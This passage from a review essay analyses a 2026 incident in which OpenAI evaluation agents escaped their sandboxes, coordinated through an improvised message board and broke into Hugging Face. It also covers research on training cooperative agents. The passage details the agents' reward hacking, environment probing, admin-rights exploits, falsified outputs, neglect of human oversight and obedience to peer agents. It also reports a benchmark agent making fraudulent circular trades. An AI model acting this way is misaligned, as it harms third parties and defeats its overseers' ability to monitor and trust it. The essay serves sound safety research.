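Equally skilled models can therefore behave very differently, and some evidence suggests that this is also true of competing agents. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates 90 days of trade among six agents in the coffee business. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned far more than the others. Under pressure to meet performance targets, Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income, but Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. High earnings evidently don't require a willingness to make such trades. Capability and alignment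 could still conflict during one model's training, as they did when models rewarded for persuading a juror began inventing more evidence. Sonnet 5.5's refusals don't show whether further training on profit would lead it to accept the trades.

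## What OpenAI reported from training frontier agents in 2026

After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI looked back through its own training runs, which outsiders who compare finished models cannot do. On 26 August 2026 it published a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Both concern far more capable models than those in the experiments described earlier. But OpenAI was describing its own conduct, chose what to publish, and reported no controlled comparison of training methods.

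In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to see the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and it disclosed this the next day.

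The July events took place during an evaluation, which scores a model without updating it, so they show only how IM1 behaved after training. We need to look at the training runs of May and June to learn how it came to behave that way.

### Isolated runs that became multi-agent

OpenAI trained IM1 and several other research models with reinforcement learning. It intended the agents to work alone in most training samples. In an unspecified fraction of samples, it enabled features that let a model delegate parts of its task to other agents and exchange messages with them.

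Many of the supposedly isolated agents shared a service for downloading software packages, and they could write to it. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach left a note there asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly with information from these notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in July did not understand its significance.

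This unintentionally turned single-agent training into multi-agent training. OpenAI gives an invented but typical message in which one agent tells the others that the answer to question 12 is 42 and asks for the answer to question 19. If an agent working on question 12 copies that answer and earns a reward, the update makes the model more likely to look for such notes and use them. If another agent supplies the answer to question 19, the update also makes asking more likely. Giving away an answer earns the giver nothing directly, but when an agent offers answers and asks for others in the same message, a reward can reinforce both. OpenAI has not published its reward for these tasks, so this is only a plausible account of how the habit could have developed.

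### Cheating and probing

OpenAI says four patterns of misalignment contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Each resembles behaviour that developers want.

To find out when the reward hacking began, OpenAI reviewed its training records, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It used a weakness in the test setup to obtain the original, then submitted a copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no control for this. It gained administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Both agents earned a positive reward.

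Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to IM1. In at least one of those runs, the model also probed its environment more, such as by searching for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of its tools. OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour, and that this may have made IM1 more likely to use similar techniques in July.

The same resourcefulness is often useful. Finding an existing bug fix in an earlier version of the code saves a programmer time, but it is cheating when an agent is being tested on whether it can fix the bug itself. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it difficult to distinguish useful resourcefulness from cheating during training.

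These trends support only half of the drift claim, the fall in alignment. OpenAI did not publish the models' task scores alongside their rates of cheating. Rewards would be a poor substitute for task scores, because the agent that copied the library was rewarded without showing that it could write one.

OpenAI's measurements may also overstate the trends. After the incident, it improved its monitors to catch more of the behaviour seen in July. If the models' reasoning came to resemble the reasoning seen in July as training went on, these monitors would catch late cases more reliably than early ones, making the rise look steeper than it was. OpenAI's chart of probing covers only part of one run. The trend is still plausible, particularly since OpenAI found individual cases in which cheating earned a reward, but its size is uncertain.

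In July, the cheating did not raise the agents' scores. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym requires, but a paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Many agents that already had the right answer kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

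### Persistence on tasks that may be impossible

Long tasks need agents that keep going when their first few approaches fail, and OpenAI considers this persistence crucial for solving complex problems. It becomes dangerous when there is no legitimate approach left to find. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as the other 700:

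$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

This is good evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck. It doesn't show that the tasks were impossible, since a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the agents could do, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. Long reasoning may weaken a model's principles, but agents that work for longer also have more chances to come across the board. Comparing how often agents joined per hour of work early and late in their runs would help distinguish these explanations.

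OpenAI reported no trend in persistence during training, so its account doesn't show whether these training runs made IM1 more persistent or the model was already persistent when they began.

### Communication and borrowed goals

OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool so that they can divide up large jobs and finish them faster. While investigating the incident, it found rare cases in training where agents without this tool improvised a substitute. It then measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs that contributed to IM1. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

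The rise may have come from the model learning to make better use of contact with other agents, or from a change in its surroundings. An agent that finds an empty shared folder can only leave a note, while one that finds hundreds of messages can exchange data straight away. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by showing early and late versions of the model the same messages, but it reports no such test.

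Delegation also requires a subagent, meaning an agent to which another agent assigns part of a job, to accept goals from other agents as well as from humans. In July, agents also trusted unfamiliar agents in this way. One paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued.

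Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. OpenAI concludes that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with, and plans to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It does not report whether this pattern became more or less common during training, either.

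### The independent investigation

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out a separate investigation of the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

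About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. We can't assume that the other agents would have joined at the same rate, because those that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

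Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
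| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they were testing | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, reward hacking explains the attack better than obedience to other agents. Nearly every agent was looking for information that would help it pass, and only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour. Other agents may still have influenced the attack less directly, because the mistaken belief that the scorer would check agents' methods also spread through the board.

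Some agents helped others at their own expense. Agents tried to crash the programs they were supposed to be testing to find out whether the system would load an easier version, although a crash would almost certainly make the agent fail. Others arranged to send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their work and could no longer benefit from it. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose, but at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

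The agents treated one another generously, unlike the greedy agents that Piche and colleagues found. But they were still misaligned, because they harmed a company outside the group and defeated the purpose of the test.

Working together made the agents more capable in some respects. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. For example, an agent that stops running when it submits its work can't see how the scorer behaves afterwards, but it can arrange for other agents to receive that information. The group also wasted effort: agents overwrote one another's work, and during the period studied, they never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

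The agents rarely considered telling a human what was happening. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that told anyone. At least 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had falsified, although the known cases were small and obvious tests. The agents were usually trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

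These findings depend heavily on AI analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and it had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They also warned that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

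OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigation did not cover the message boards of May and June or how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work therefore supports the account of what agents did in July, but neither confirms nor contradicts the trends OpenAI reported from training.

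### From sanctioned to covert collaboration

OpenAI believes that the improvised collaboration began as generalisation from its official multi-agent training, where working with other agents is beneficial. On this view, models learned to look for collaborators and then did so in tasks where they had neither the tool nor permission to collaborate. If this is right, the training produced both a useful skill and the misconduct, and OpenAI could lose the skill if it dropped the training to prevent the misconduct.

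The behaviour on the July board looks like the sanctioned kind. One agent took over from the agent that had started the board and began assigning tasks. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues don't describe the other agents as its subagents, but the arrangement is much like a main agent delegating to subagents. An OpenAI researcher also told them that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions, but they did not investigate this.

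The agents' generosity may be further evidence. An agent rewarded only for its own result has little reason to sacrifice its run for an unfamiliar agent. If OpenAI's official training gives a group of agents a shared reward for their joint result, helping the group would have raised each agent's own reward, and the habit could have carried over. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not said how it divides rewards between a main agent and its subagents. The models could also have learned this behavior without multi-agent training, by imitating the many examples of teamwork and self-sacrifice in human text.

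OpenAI's description of how the channels began gives the claim less support. Agents often wrote the first notes as a form of memory or to test a system, and other agents then found them and realised they were not alone. Neither step obviously requires practice at collaboration. The agent that asked for the missing file on 12 May thought its note would probably not work, which sounds more like a last resort than a trained habit. Training in collaboration would better explain why agents that found the notes then started answering them instead of going back to their own tasks.

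IM1 could also have learned covert collaboration directly. OpenAI says that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier, unintended board was available, and that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. IM1 may therefore have repeated in July what had earned rewards in May and June, regardless of what it had learned from the official tool. This would explain the July board but not why agents first began to communicate in May, so each account could be true of a different stage.

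Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the cause probably isn't unique to IM1. But we can't use this to determine whether official multi-agent training is responsible unless we know which of those companies use it.

OpenAI has not published a training run without the official collaboration tool, or said whether models with more multi-agent training improvised more channels. A good test would be to train four copies of one model on the same tasks. Two would train on samples with the official tool, and two on the same number of single-agent samples. In each pair, one copy would train where agents could leave messages for one another, and the other would train in strict isolation. OpenAI could then give all four the same unsolved tasks and a place to leave notes.

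If the isolated copy trained with the tool collaborated covertly and the isolated copy trained without it did not, the likely cause would be generalisation. If only the two copies that had been able to leave messages collaborated covertly, the likely cause would be direct learning. If all four copies collaborated covertly, neither kind of training would be necessary for the behaviour. Even a small version of this experiment would be more informative than further study of the July transcripts, because every IM1 agent in them came from a model with the same training history.

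### Broken tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

Other causes explain the cheating better than they explain the collaboration. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve by the intended method. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks. Only 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, perhaps because some models got the right answer by another method. By either figure, many agents could only give up or cheat, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up. Large reasoning budgets let them continue, in some cases for days.

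The same combination had appeared in training. The agent that left the note on 12 May was missing a file it needed. OpenAI found that probing was especially common when tools or internet access were unavailable or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says the scale of its runs makes it hard to catch them all. A faulty task is worse in training than in a test because an agent that gets round the fault by breaking the rules may earn a reward for it.

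Willison (2026), a software developer, suspects the most important fact is that the behaviour began during training on rewards that a program can check. Such training can lead an agent to cheat even when no other agents are involved. Fortune (2026) reports that METR tested how long GPT-5.6 Sol can work autonomously, but could not confidently assess its abilities because it tried to cheat so often. A developer that stopped training agents to collaborate could therefore still have agents that cheat alone.

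However, agents that cheat together are more dangerous than agents that cheat alone. Because these agents had a shared service, hundreds of them could use a single discovery instead of each having to find its own way out of its environment and into Hugging Face. Reward hacks spread between coding agents in a similar way in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Broken tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help, but the shared service let them find it, and closing it would have limited the damage whatever the agents had learned.

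The missing safeguards also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. Monitors of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI had not applied to these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

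This shows that OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm without retraining the models. Training may still have contributed to the harm, since instructions can suppress a learned habit without removing it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, rules in the prompt stopped working once training rewarded persuasion alone. OpenAI's test measured damage to infrastructure, not whether agents still sought one another out. OpenAI also doesn't report how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved legitimately under the stricter instructions, so any resulting loss in capability is unknown.

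## Trials of training that takes other agents' interests into account

OpenAI reduced the harm its agents could do by changing the instructions and software around them, without retraining the models. Another approach is to change the training so that an agent's updates also depend on what happens to other agents. Researchers first tried this with small networks in simple games, and three recent studies have applied related ideas to language models.

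### Rewarding agents for others' payoffs

The simplest version of this training rewards every agent with the sum of all agents' payoffs, but this gives them no incentive to stop cooperating with a partner that exploits them. Credit assignment also gets harder as the group grows, because more of each agent's reward comes from what others did.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, kept each agent's own payoff and subtracted penalties for inequality. In a group of N agents with payoffs r₁ to r_N, agent i's reward is

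$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The first penalty is a simple model of envy and grows when others earn more than the agent. The second models guilt and grows when the agent earns more than they do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the guilt penalty reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β. Cooperating with a cooperator earns 3, so it is the better choice if β is above 0.4. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Two defectors earn the same amount, so neither incurs an envy or guilt penalty, and one that switched to cooperating alone would earn 0 and incur an envy penalty.

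Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them cleaned regularly and the group collected far more apples. Envy did not help. In Harvest, apples never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined others for overeating. Each fine took 1 point from the agent itself and 50 from its target.

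Both remedies had drawbacks. Fines used up much of what the group gained in Harvest, and Hughes and colleagues found that agents with guilt were easy to exploit unless most of the group had it too.

Information about the group's welfare can also improve performance without being part of the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a program to control all ten agents in a version of Cleanup, then revise it three times. The group earned an average of 2.75 points per step when the model received measures such as equality and sustainability, and 1.79 when it received only the average reward. Those measures can show whether too many or too few agents are cleaning. The evidence is limited because each condition had three runs, the two conditions' ranges overlapped, and the model's weights never changed.

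### Shaping what the other agent learns

A cooperative agent is less exploitable if it can give its partner a reason to cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an opponent-shaping method called LOLA that does this. Let V¹ and V² be the two agents' expected total rewards, and θ¹ and θ² the parameters of their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

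$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here Δθ² is agent 2's next learning step and η is its learning rate. The step depends on θ¹ because agent 2 learns from how agent 1 behaves. LOLA therefore differentiates through the step to calculate how a small change in agent 1's policy would alter what agent 2 learns next. If agent 1 becomes more likely to return cooperation, agent 2's next step will move further towards cooperating, which gives agent 1 a benefit that an ordinary learner's update leaves out.

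In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, even though each agent maximised only its own reward. LOLA agents can also exploit other learners. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent received more reward.

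LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022), a later study, points out that this assumption is wrong when, for example, both agents use LOLA. LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. An advantage is the difference between the total reward an agent can expect after a particular pair of moves and what it could expect before either agent moved. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action in round t more likely if its own advantage, A¹ₜ, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

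$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The sum is over agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with γ giving recent rounds more weight. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term favours actions that help the partner if earlier rounds went well for agent 1, and actions that hurt the partner if they went badly.

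The formula comes from the assumption that the partner tends to choose moves that are worth more to it. Agent 1 can't choose the partner's moves, but its later responses affect how much those moves are worth. Agent 1 makes helping more rewarding by treating the partner well after a helpful move.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose agent 1 cooperates in round 1 and its partner cooperates half the time. Agent 1 earns 3 or 0, with an average of 1.5, so its advantage is +1.5 or −1.5. In round 2, the partner always cooperates and agent 1 cooperates half the time. Agent 1 then earns 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, giving advantages of −1 and +1. The partner earns 3 or 0, giving it advantages of +1.5 and −1.5. With β and γ both set to 1, the results are:

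| Partner in round 1 | Agent 1 in round 2 | Own advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | −1 | 1.5 × 1.5 = +2.25 | +1.25 |
| Cooperated | Defects | +1 | −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25 | −1.25 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | 1.5 × −1.5 = −2.25 | −3.25 |
| Defected | Defects | +1 | −1.5 × −1.5 = +2.25 | +3.25 |

Ordinary training would reinforce defection in both cases. Advantage Alignment reinforces cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, which is tit-for-tat.

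In this example, β, the strength of the added term, must exceed about 0.44 for cooperation to get a positive total. Piche and colleagues found that training stayed close to greedy play if β was too small. If it was too large, agents could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For each game, the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably avoided greedy play.

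To use Advantage Alignment with language models, Piche and colleagues needed to estimate each agent's expected reward with little computation. A second neural network can do this, but it often makes language-model training unstable. Sampling several replies at every point in a conversation would take too much computation, because each round creates new conversations to continue. They instead used the group-relative baseline from their ordinary training, which compares complete games played from the same random seed. Both agents' advantages can be calculated from these games, so Advantage Alignment took no longer than ordinary training, at about 48 hours per run in Trust-and-Split on one Nvidia H100 chip.

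### Gains and costs in own reward

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in each game. They compared the resulting agents with greedy agents from ordinary training and with cooperative agents trained on the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent named in the row.

| Agent | Partner: cooperator | Partner: Advantage Alignment | Partner: greedy |
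|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 37.1 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Greedy | 50.6 | 30.0 | 27.5 |

Two Advantage Alignment agents earned about 50% more than two greedy agents. With a greedy partner, an Advantage Alignment agent earned 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have, while a cooperator earned 10 points less. With a cooperator as its partner, the Advantage Alignment agent earned 5.7 points less than a greedy agent would have.

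Two of the eight runs behind these averages ended in greedy play. If the agents from those two runs earned the 27.5 points usual for greedy play against copies of themselves, the other six runs averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The same two runs may explain why Advantage Alignment agents appear to exploit cooperators. If the agents from those runs scored 50.6 to the cooperator's 17.5, as ordinary greedy agents did, both sides averaged about 43 in the other six.

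Results in the other games were similar. In Split No-Comm, averaged over random item values, two Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 points each, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents. Against a greedy partner, they protected themselves and earned 82.0, only 0.5 less than a greedy agent did. They did exploit cooperators in this game, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 102.7, and two failed runs would not explain the whole gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned close to the full 3 points per round against copies of themselves.

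Removing the added term from the method made every run greedy. Training without earlier versions of the model as partners returned agents to greedy scores in Split No-Comm, and removing the group-relative baseline lowered the average score in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games.

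The method may be fragile. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo3, so better tuning might have prevented this.

### Penalties for exploitation, collusion and outside harm

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, take a more direct approach and subtract three penalties from the agent's payoff:

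$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

Here u is the average payoff against the main training partners. The penalty e is the extra payoff that adversarial opponents earn against the agent, and c is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination with a partner inclined to collude. The third penalty, x, measures wider harm, such as failed negotiations or an auction that gives an item to a bidder who values it less than another does. Each λ is the weight of one penalty in a particular game.

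The researchers trained small Gemma and Qwen models to imitate expert strategies, then applied GRPO with the penalties. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, an auction, two kinds of negotiation, and three-card Kuhn poker. The table compares the original models with the best trained versions. "Exploitability" is the first penalty before weighting, so lower is better.

| Game | Model | Payoff before | Payoff after | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
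|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 2.74 | 2.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 1.64 | 2.38 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation, several items | Gemma | 6.04 | 10.93 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Negotiation, one item | Qwen | 1.08 | 2.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
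| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Payoffs rose in seven of the eight cases, and exploitability fell in five. But the training also rewarded payoff, so payoffs might have risen more without the penalties. To measure how the penalties affected task reward, Arumugam and colleagues would have needed a run with all the penalties set to zero and further runs with one penalty removed at a time, but they report neither. They report collusion only as part of a combined safety score, so we can't tell how much it changed.

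It is also doubtful that the penalties affected training. GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so a penalty shared by the whole group cancels out. If two attempts earn 3 and 1 and both receive a penalty of 2, their rewards become 1 and −1, but each is still one point from the average and the update is unchanged. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they solved it by estimating exploitability separately for each attempt. But their published algorithm calculates all three penalties once and subtracts the same total from every attempt. Even under their description, the collusion and wider-harm penalties are the same for the whole group and so have no effect. Ordinary reward training may therefore explain most of the gains.

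Their one ablation doesn't resolve this. Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.31 when attempts were scored round by round and 0.33 when whole games were scored. The choice of games also makes the results look better than they should. In the main comparison, each model played only the negotiation game that suited it better. In the other negotiation game, each model ended up easier to exploit than it had been originally.

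The imitation stage showed that teaching cooperation by example can make a model easier to exploit. Gemma learned to concede too much by imitating the expert strategies, which raised its exploitability in the negotiation over several items from 0.06 to 6.03. Reinforcement learning then lowered its exploitability to 0.14.

### Training opposing views to agree

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to settle disagreements about values. Two copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a dilemma under opposing instructions, such as minimising cost and insisting on the best quality. Only one copy learns from the conversation. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the copies have agreed on a concrete plan. If they agree within seven turns, the learning copy writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. Otherwise, the reward is zero. GRPO compares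 eight conversations about the same dilemma and updates the model on the conversations but not on the final write-ups.

The score measures "Collective Agency", a goal the researchers proposed in earlier work. This goal combines knowledge, benevolence, power and the ability to keep adapting. A high score is therefore weak evidence of honesty or obedience.

They compared the negotiation-trained model with the original and with a single-agent version, which had learned the same goal from open-ended questions without negotiating. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the first model in each pair, leaving out inconsistent judgements. For these results, the models sampled their answers at random. When they always chose the most likely next word, the negotiation-trained model's leads were smaller, and the single-agent version still did better on open-ended questions.

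| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Single-agent against original | 41.8% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 72.8% | 40.4% |

Each trained model did better on the kind of task it had practised. Negotiation training could explain why the model that received it did worse on the other kind, but the two models also learned from different questions. Training a single agent on the same dilemmas would show whether negotiation itself caused the gap.

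General ability changed little. The score for following instructions rose from 85.5% to 85.9%, and scores on two mathematics competitions rose by about 2 points each. The score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 28.6% to 26.6%. These changes are within the variation between test runs, but the tests are too small to rule out a modest loss. Each mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

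The trained model also reached agreement faster, in 1.64 rounds on average instead of 2.07. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect premature compromise. The reward depends on reaching agreement and on the plan's score, but not directly on how well the plan serves either side's instructions. An agent can therefore earn a high reward while giving up what its side wanted.

One of their examples shows the danger. A client confesses to a therapist that he committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One copy has instructions to protect confidentiality, and the other has instructions to pursue justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends encouraging the client to come forward and wrongly claims that this ensures the prisoner's exoneration, even though the client may refuse. GPT-5.2 still preferred this answer and criticised the original model's answer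 for overpromising exoneration.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and "cooperate" means charging a high price. Each earns 3 points if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. Cooperating therefore raises their joint profit from 2 to 6, and the increase comes from customers paying more.

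The Advantage Alignment update includes only the players' own advantages, so if the players are sellers, it leaves out their customers' interests. It would train the sellers to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cuts its prices. LOLA could produce the same behaviour, and rewarding each seller with their joint profit would also encourage high prices. Penalties for envy and guilt would not prevent price-fixing either, since both sellers earn the same. Ordinary selfish training, which did badly in the social dilemmas, would push prices down and leave customers better off.

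The reward therefore has to include the customers' loss. If a seller loses more than 2 points whenever it charges the high price, two sellers that fix prices earn less than two that compete, so they have no reason to collude. Arumugam and colleagues' third penalty generalizes this idea. They describe a hypothetical case in which two companies' purchasing agents settle into a pricing pattern that benefits both companies but raises consumers' costs. But such a penalty covers only the harms that developers think to measure, and OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had no part in their test.

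Piche and colleagues' games have no outsiders, such as customers, whom cooperation could affect, so their results can't show whether agents would learn to cooperate only when it is harmless. A better test would mix games in which cooperation helps outsiders with games in which it hurts them, and measure whether agents learn to tell the two apart.

### Small games and unknown partners

Most of this evidence comes from two-player games that last ten rounds or fewer. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups that adds a term for each other agent. Every term uses the same total of the agent's own past advantages, regardless of which agents caused them. If one of the other agents causes a loss, the formula as written therefore favours actions that hurt all of them. Larger groups might need a way to direct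 retaliation at the agent responsible.

A developer also usually can't control how its agent's partners learn. Advantage Alignment requires the partner's advantages during training, which a rival company would be unlikely to share. Piche and colleagues avoid this problem by training one model to play both sides, and the trained agent needs only the information available to it in the game. It also remained robust when a new agent trained against it.

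Whether a developer gains by using Advantage Alignment depends on its agents' partners. In Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent scores on average 11.6 points more than a greedy agent when the partner also uses Advantage Alignment, and 1.3 points less when the partner is greedy. If every partner is one of these two types, Advantage Alignment scores higher overall once more than about 10% of partners use it. But a greedy agent scores 5.7 points more against an unconditional cooperator, so it does better overall if such cooperators outnumber Advantage Alignment partners by more than about two to one. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B were trusting enough for a small model to exploit, so a developer whose agents mostly meet models like these may still gain more by training selfishly.

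## Trials of training agents to check, attack and correct each other

Agents that learn to respect a partner's interests may still cooperate with that partner at everyone else's expense. Some researchers have instead trained agents to check one another's work, attack one another's defences or correct one another's answers. This could reduce capability if the agents become too cautious, or if learning to check weakens their other skills.

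### An early cost: answers that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. When the reward depended only on the final answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

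The researchers then set up a game between a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier". They prompted the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky one for convincing it with incorrect solutions. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by training on problems with known answers, and each round added the latest provers' solutions to its training data. By the end, contractors found the helpful prover's solutions about as easy to judge as the starting model's.

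The model trained for legibility was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", though they show its size only in charts. They think their result may overstate the loss, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. Instead, one model could reason freely and another could then write a readable version.

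The tax may also come partly from the game's design. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. The researchers suggest shared weights as a possible reason, since the same network was also learning to give wrong answers.

### How accurate feedback teaches agents to stop checking

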